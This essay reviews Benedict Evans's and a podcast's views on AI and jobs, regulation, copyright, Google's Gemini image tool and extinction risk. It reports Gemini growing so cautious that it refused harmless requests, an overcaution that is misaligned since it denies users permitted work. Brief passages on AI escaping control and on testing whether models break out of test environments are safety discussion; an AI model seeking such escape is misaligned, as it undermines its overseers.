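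In a talk covered by Semafor's *Workers need to figure out their ‘real’ job in AI age* (2026), Evans contrasted lift operators, whom automatic lifts replaced, with accountants, whose numbers grew by 60% in the decade after spreadsheets arrived. Passengers wanted to get to another floor, and an automatic lift did that better. This is clear in hindsight, but someone in 1950 could have argued that passengers were also paying for safety and courtesy. Asking what the customer buys is a sensible way to think about a job, though the answer may not always be clear in time.

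The same question applies to whole businesses. In *19 April 2026*, Evans (2026) recalled that newspapers had expected the internet to save them printing costs, without realising that those costs had protected them from competitors. In September's "Looking for friction", the hosts asked how many companies depend on "making it too hard to bother", and what happens if "the marginal cost of arguing goes to zero". A gym that depends on members who never get round to cancelling would be in trouble if software cancelled for them. Friction also deters some dishonest customers. Evans had noted in July that AI makes it easy to add damage to a photograph of a van and send it to the insurer.

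The hosts were still looking for the point of leverage on 10 November, when they made it the title of an episode. They accepted that a world-changing technology changes everything for some industries and is only a useful tool for others, and asked which industries would fall into each group with AI.

### The evidence on work

In the spring Uber said it had already used up its 2026 budget for AI coding, but its chief operating officer said it wasn't always easy to point to specific gains. Evans saw this as a common problem early on, when people can more easily say they love a tool than prove how much more they are producing. The tools may do less than their users believe, or companies may not yet have learned to measure the tools' effects. Uber's experience is consistent with either answer to Evans's earlier question about time and product.

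The best evidence against Evans is in software. In February he complained that a model could build a website but couldn't "put the red box in the green box". Two months later, he reported that software engineers were using thousands of times more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and that agentic coding was finding "massive product-market fit". His scepticism about what the models could do has held up poorly, but his distinction between a task and a job has held up better. According to Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, software engineers now mainly check and maintain code that AI has written, but companies still need them. In July Evans cited figures from the job site Indeed that showed a surge in software development jobs, from a low base. Programmers are also the tool-builders in his account, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly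 lawyers or video editors will follow.

For employment more widely, Noahpinion quotes Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), who found that Danish employers had reorganised tasks around chatbots with no measurable effect on pay or hours, and could rule out changes larger than 2%. That fits the jobs argument, but their results end two years after ChatGPT's launch, before coding agents became widely used.

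Averages like these can also hide what happens to young workers. A profession can avoid shrinking overall, as accounting did, while having less work for beginners. The retired accountant's first job was filling in the graph paper, which gave her a way into the profession even if the client wasn't paying for the graph paper itself.

In May, Evans had linked to a survey in which American companies expected AI to make them need more junior staff, and to a paper that tied changes in employment to working from home rather than to AI. Companies' expectations are weaker evidence than data on whom they employ. The two causes the paper considers are hard to tell apart because jobs that people can do from home are often the ones that AI can help with.

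## Regulation, chatbot answers and AI doom

Evans and Cowan-Brown were discussing regulation well before AI became their main subject. In their September 2021 episode, "Regulation - Who will notice?", they asked whether structural change was coming to the industry and whom it would affect. Evans gave an answer in a March 2024 piece, *Who cares about tech regulation?*, where he argued that most people in technology would hardly notice. Politicians were mainly angry about content moderation and privacy, but very few of the thousands of companies founded in Silicon Valley each year are social networks, and not many more depend on advertising. Even at Apple, an EU rule that messaging apps must work with one another matters a lot to the iMessage team but barely at all to people who work on chips.

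This argument is convincing for laws on social networks and app stores, but less so for laws on AI models, because a company that sells dull business software may now build it on those models.

### Three ways to say no

In May 2022 the hosts asked what a technology company means when it says no to a government. Evans published his written version, *When tech says ‘no’*, in August 2023. Every industry objects to every new rule, so politicians learn to discount the objections. Evans thought discounting them was risky because "no" can mean three different things.

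Often it only means that a rule is annoying. The EU requires marketplaces such as Airbnb to let people they ban appeal. A company may find this bureaucratic, but it can comply without much harm to its product.

Sometimes the company is warning that a rule will do serious damage. Canada told Google and Meta to pay newspapers for links to their stories in search or on Facebook. The companies said they would rather stop showing news, and the government wrongly thought they were bluffing. The EU did listen when it was warned about an early draft of a law that would have made messaging apps open up to "any" third party, which Evans pointed out would include spammers.

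A company may also mean that it can't do what the government wants. Engineers don't know how to build encryption that lets in one country's police and keeps out another country's spies. Politicians usually reply that engineers should try harder, which Evans's old boss Marc Andreessen called the "nerd harder" argument.

In *Pants on Fire*, a blogger who liked this classification objected that companies often lie about which "no" they mean. Uber told the city of Calgary in 2015 that its proposed rules were unworkable. The city passed all but one of them, and Uber kept operating there. The blogger also noticed that independent experts had agreed with the companies in Evans's examples of harmful or impossible rules. Checking whether independent experts agree is a useful test, and Evans doesn't offer one of his own. It is harder to apply to AI, because many of the people who know most about the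 newest models work for the companies that make them.

### Who owns the picture, and who gets paid

The hosts approached AI policy through particular disputes. On 2 April 2023 they asked who owns the result when someone spends an hour typing prompts into the image generator Midjourney, and thought the easy answers were "probably wrong". By late August, in *Generative AI and intellectual property*, Evans was sure at least that an image generator is a tool, like a camera. He argued that anyone can buy the camera Cartier-Bresson used and press the button, but photography is about where to point it and which picture to choose.

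This may show who the artist is, but Evans doesn't say who owns the copyright. The comparison is also weaker for copyright, because a photographer usually controls far more of the picture than someone who types a sentence and picks one of the results.

Later in April the hosts discussed Reddit and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, both of which had said they would charge AI companies to train on their content. In the August essay, Evans explains why it is hard to decide who should be paid. A model learns patterns from a vast amount of text, so it doesn't need any particular novel or article, but it does need nearly all of them together. He finds it unsatisfactory to tell people that the technology relies on everyone's work and is worth a trillion dollars, but that each person's share is too small to pay for. A site like Reddit can bargain where a single writer can't,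 because it holds millions of people's posts. But the site gets the money, and the people who wrote the posts may get none of it.

Evans also wrote that models don't keep the text they learn from, which is too strong because a model can memorise passages that appear often in its training data. His point about scale is more convincing. He thought it absurd for a newspaper to charge for a link, but found its complaint much more reasonable when ChatGPT reads ten newspapers and summarises the day's headlines. Nobody would mind if an intern did the same for one employer. Evans compared this difference in scale to the one between police officers carrying photographs of wanted people and a face recognition camera on every street corner. He left open what the law should be.

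### Gemini and the "right answer"

In early February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could make pictures of people, then paused it about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Google has users all over the world, it wanted them to see a range of people when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. It tuned the system to do this but failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Over time the model also became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

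In *Google Gemini and AI bias* (3 March 2024), the hosts wrote that Google had "egg on its face" but that "this isn't easy", and asked whether a chatbot should always give the "right answer". They predicted that generative AI would bring back "all the arguments and panics" of the past decade over what social networks should remove or promote.

A rule to give the right answer doesn't settle much. There is no single right picture of someone walking a dog, so Google has to choose what to show. If it does no tuning, the training data in effect determines the picture. Other questions have accurate answers that a company shouldn't give. In *The problem of AI ethics*, published 20 days after the episode, Evans used the example of someone asking a search engine for the best way to kill themselves. People also disagree about the right answers to some political questions, and a chatbot usually gives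 one reply, while a search engine can list several pages. Questions about voting deadlines, which chatbots often got wrong in 2026, are easier because everyone can at least agree on the answer.

Evans's grandfather imagined a version of this problem in a science fiction story he published in 1946 under the name Murray Leinster. In the story, which Evans recounts in *Ways to think about AGI*, a networked computer starts helpfully answering every request, including those for undetectable poisons and ways to rob a bank, and people panic until they work out what to unplug.

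Raghavan said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never produce embarrassing or offensive results again. In Evans's terms, Google was saying that it couldn't do what people wanted, which was probably true. But that doesn't excuse this failure, which Google's own tuning caused.

Evans was more dismissive in an interview with Contagious at the start of that year. He said that there was already plenty of fake content and that the real issue was how it spread, which made it a problem for Facebook and Google. He described a "moral panic carnival" whose promoters had moved on from saying Facebook was destroying democracy to saying AI was.

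### Whether a law can cover "AI"

Evans doubts that anyone can write a sensible law about AI in general. His main example in the ethics essay is the British Post Office, which in the late 1990s installed a Fujitsu computer system that wrongly showed cash missing from branches. Over 15 years the courts convicted nearly a thousand people, and at least four people killed themselves. Evans blames the Post Office, Fujitsu and the courts for refusing to admit that the software had bugs, and notes that nobody called for a database regulator in response. He also compares AI with cars, since governments don't use one law to cover crash safety, congestion, teenage drink-driving and the oil supply. He thinks AI for drug discovery and a chatbot that talks to teenagers have as little in common as those issues do.

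The comparison with cars also supports the other side. *Pants on Fire* cites the American law that made carmakers install safety features, which they disputed but which worked. Some dangers come from how people use a car and others from how the manufacturer builds it. If a medical product and a chatbot use the same model, a fault in the model can affect both, and separate rules for medicine and for chatbots might miss it. This matters most for extinction risk, where the main concern is what a very capable model might do in any setting. Evans himself says this concern is "quite independent" of everyday worries about bias and deepfakes, so his argument about everyday uses doesn't answer it.

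### No known episode about doom

AI doom is the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. No known episode title or show note of *Another Podcast* is devoted to AI doom or AGI. The word "doom" appears in only one title, "The history of doom-scrolling", a January 2021 episode about newsletters. According to a machine summary of "Working out AI questions", from May 2023, the hosts set AGI aside, but such summaries are unreliable.

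The hosts also released nothing between 29 October and 17 December 2023. During those seven weeks OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back, an obvious occasion to discuss who controls a company that says it is building AGI. But the show has had longer gaps, and the hosts may have been busy.

Evans and Cowan-Brown's silence on extinction is more noticeable in September 2026. A researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the post got 159 million views and that existential risk had gone from a fringe obsession to the thing everyone was talking about. Less than two weeks later, Evans and Cowan-Brown released an episode about friction in consumer businesses. Their November notes on Anthropic were about its share filing. None of the notes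 to the three episodes released since Coxon's post mentions extinction.

The hosts may still have discussed the subject at length in the recordings, but the notes suggest that they didn't consider it the main topic of any episode.

### Why Evans expects ordinary software

Evans's views on AGI therefore have to come from outside the podcast. His fullest known statement is *Ways to think about AGI*, from 4 May 2024. He writes that experts disagree about whether AGI is close and mostly admit that they don't know. He thinks they can't know, because there is no theory of what general intelligence is, why people have more of it than dogs, or why LLMs work as well as they do.

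He compares this with the Apollo programme. Engineers in the 1960s had a theory of gravity and knew how far away the moon was. Isaac Newton could in principle have checked whether a rocket of a given weight and thrust would get there. With AI, people can see the rocket going up but don't know how far it has to go, though Evans says it may get there.

He argues that any estimate of the risk is therefore a matter of instinct. A survey of AI scientists would only average their uncertainty, just as a survey of theologians wouldn't establish the nature of God. He also objects to defining AGI as far cleverer than people and able to escape any control, and then concluding that it is dangerous. He says AGI might turn out to be very useful and no cleverer than a dog.

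Evans then asks what anyone could do if the doomers were right. He thinks that over decades AGI will happen anyway if it can, because the science is public and chips will get cheaper and more widespread. By default he expects AI to turn into more software and more automation, with more pain and scandals, while life goes on. "At least, that's the answer I prefer myself," he adds.

Evans openly admits to a preference, which points to a gap in the argument. If nobody has a theory that can predict disaster, his default assumption that AI will be ordinary software lacks one too. He bases that assumption on history, including Marvin Minsky's claim in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Yet he also warns that AI scientists' past mistakes don't show that they are wrong now.

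Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it small. The mathematician Gowers (2026), who is about as unsure as Evans, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Evans could fairly object that the 0.1% is a guess, but Gowers's argument requires only a reasonable chance that the work will help, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

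Evans's point about futility is also too hasty. Even if people can't stop a technology for ever, they may gain a lot by delaying it and using the time to make it safer. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the institute's founder, thinks an international treaty to slow development would probably do far more than the mathematics. Evans was wrong to write that humanity isn't really looking for dangerous meteorites either. NASA has tracked asteroids for decades, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into one to test whether the impact would change the asteroid's path.

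The essay is more open-minded than Evans had been a few months earlier in an interview with Contagious, a marketing magazine. He said then that discussion of AGI reminded him of crypto, with "a lot of very cultish people talking to each other", and that AI would by default become just software, "Unless, of course, it goes to AGI and kills us all." In the essay he accepts that plenty of the doomers are sincere. He was blunter in speech than in print on this subject, although a magazine interview may not be much like a conversation with Cowan-Brown.

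### As big as the internet, and only as big

In a later interview, Evans told The Knowledge Project that he was "a centrist" who thought AI was the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He contrasted this view with comparisons to electricity or the industrial revolution. In its May 2026 introduction to *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, Lenny's Newsletter described his most controversial opinion as the view that AI matters about as much as the internet or the smartphone did, but no more.

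This is still a large claim, since the internet and smartphones changed most industries. Evans makes the claim because he thinks past platform shifts are the best available guide to this one. Each of them also looked unprecedented at the time.

But PCs and smartphones didn't carry out long tasks by themselves or do research on their successors. If AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up in a way that earlier platform shifts can't help us predict.

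Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. According to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026), this was his personal estimate, and he judged current models to be low-risk. Evans would presumably call the estimate instinct, and he would be right, but his own base case is also instinct.

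He had also suggested in 2024 that some warnings came from companies hoping to keep competitors out. That can't easily explain the warnings from Coxon, who resigned, or from deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026) urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading labs. No reply from Evans to the autumn's warnings has turned up.

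In the summary of his AGI essay on his website, Evans calls the risk "fundamentally unknown and unknowable". "Unknowable" is harder to defend than "unknown". In the essay he mentions the view that AI is at an empirical stage, in which people build and observe first and theory comes later, as Galileo came before Newton. He objects that nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and work out when ChatGPT will catch up. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but researchers can study some of the dangers without such a forecast or a theory of general intelligence. For example, they can tell a model to break out of a test environment and see whether it succeeds. The result would be weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted, and it wouldn't give a probability of extinction.
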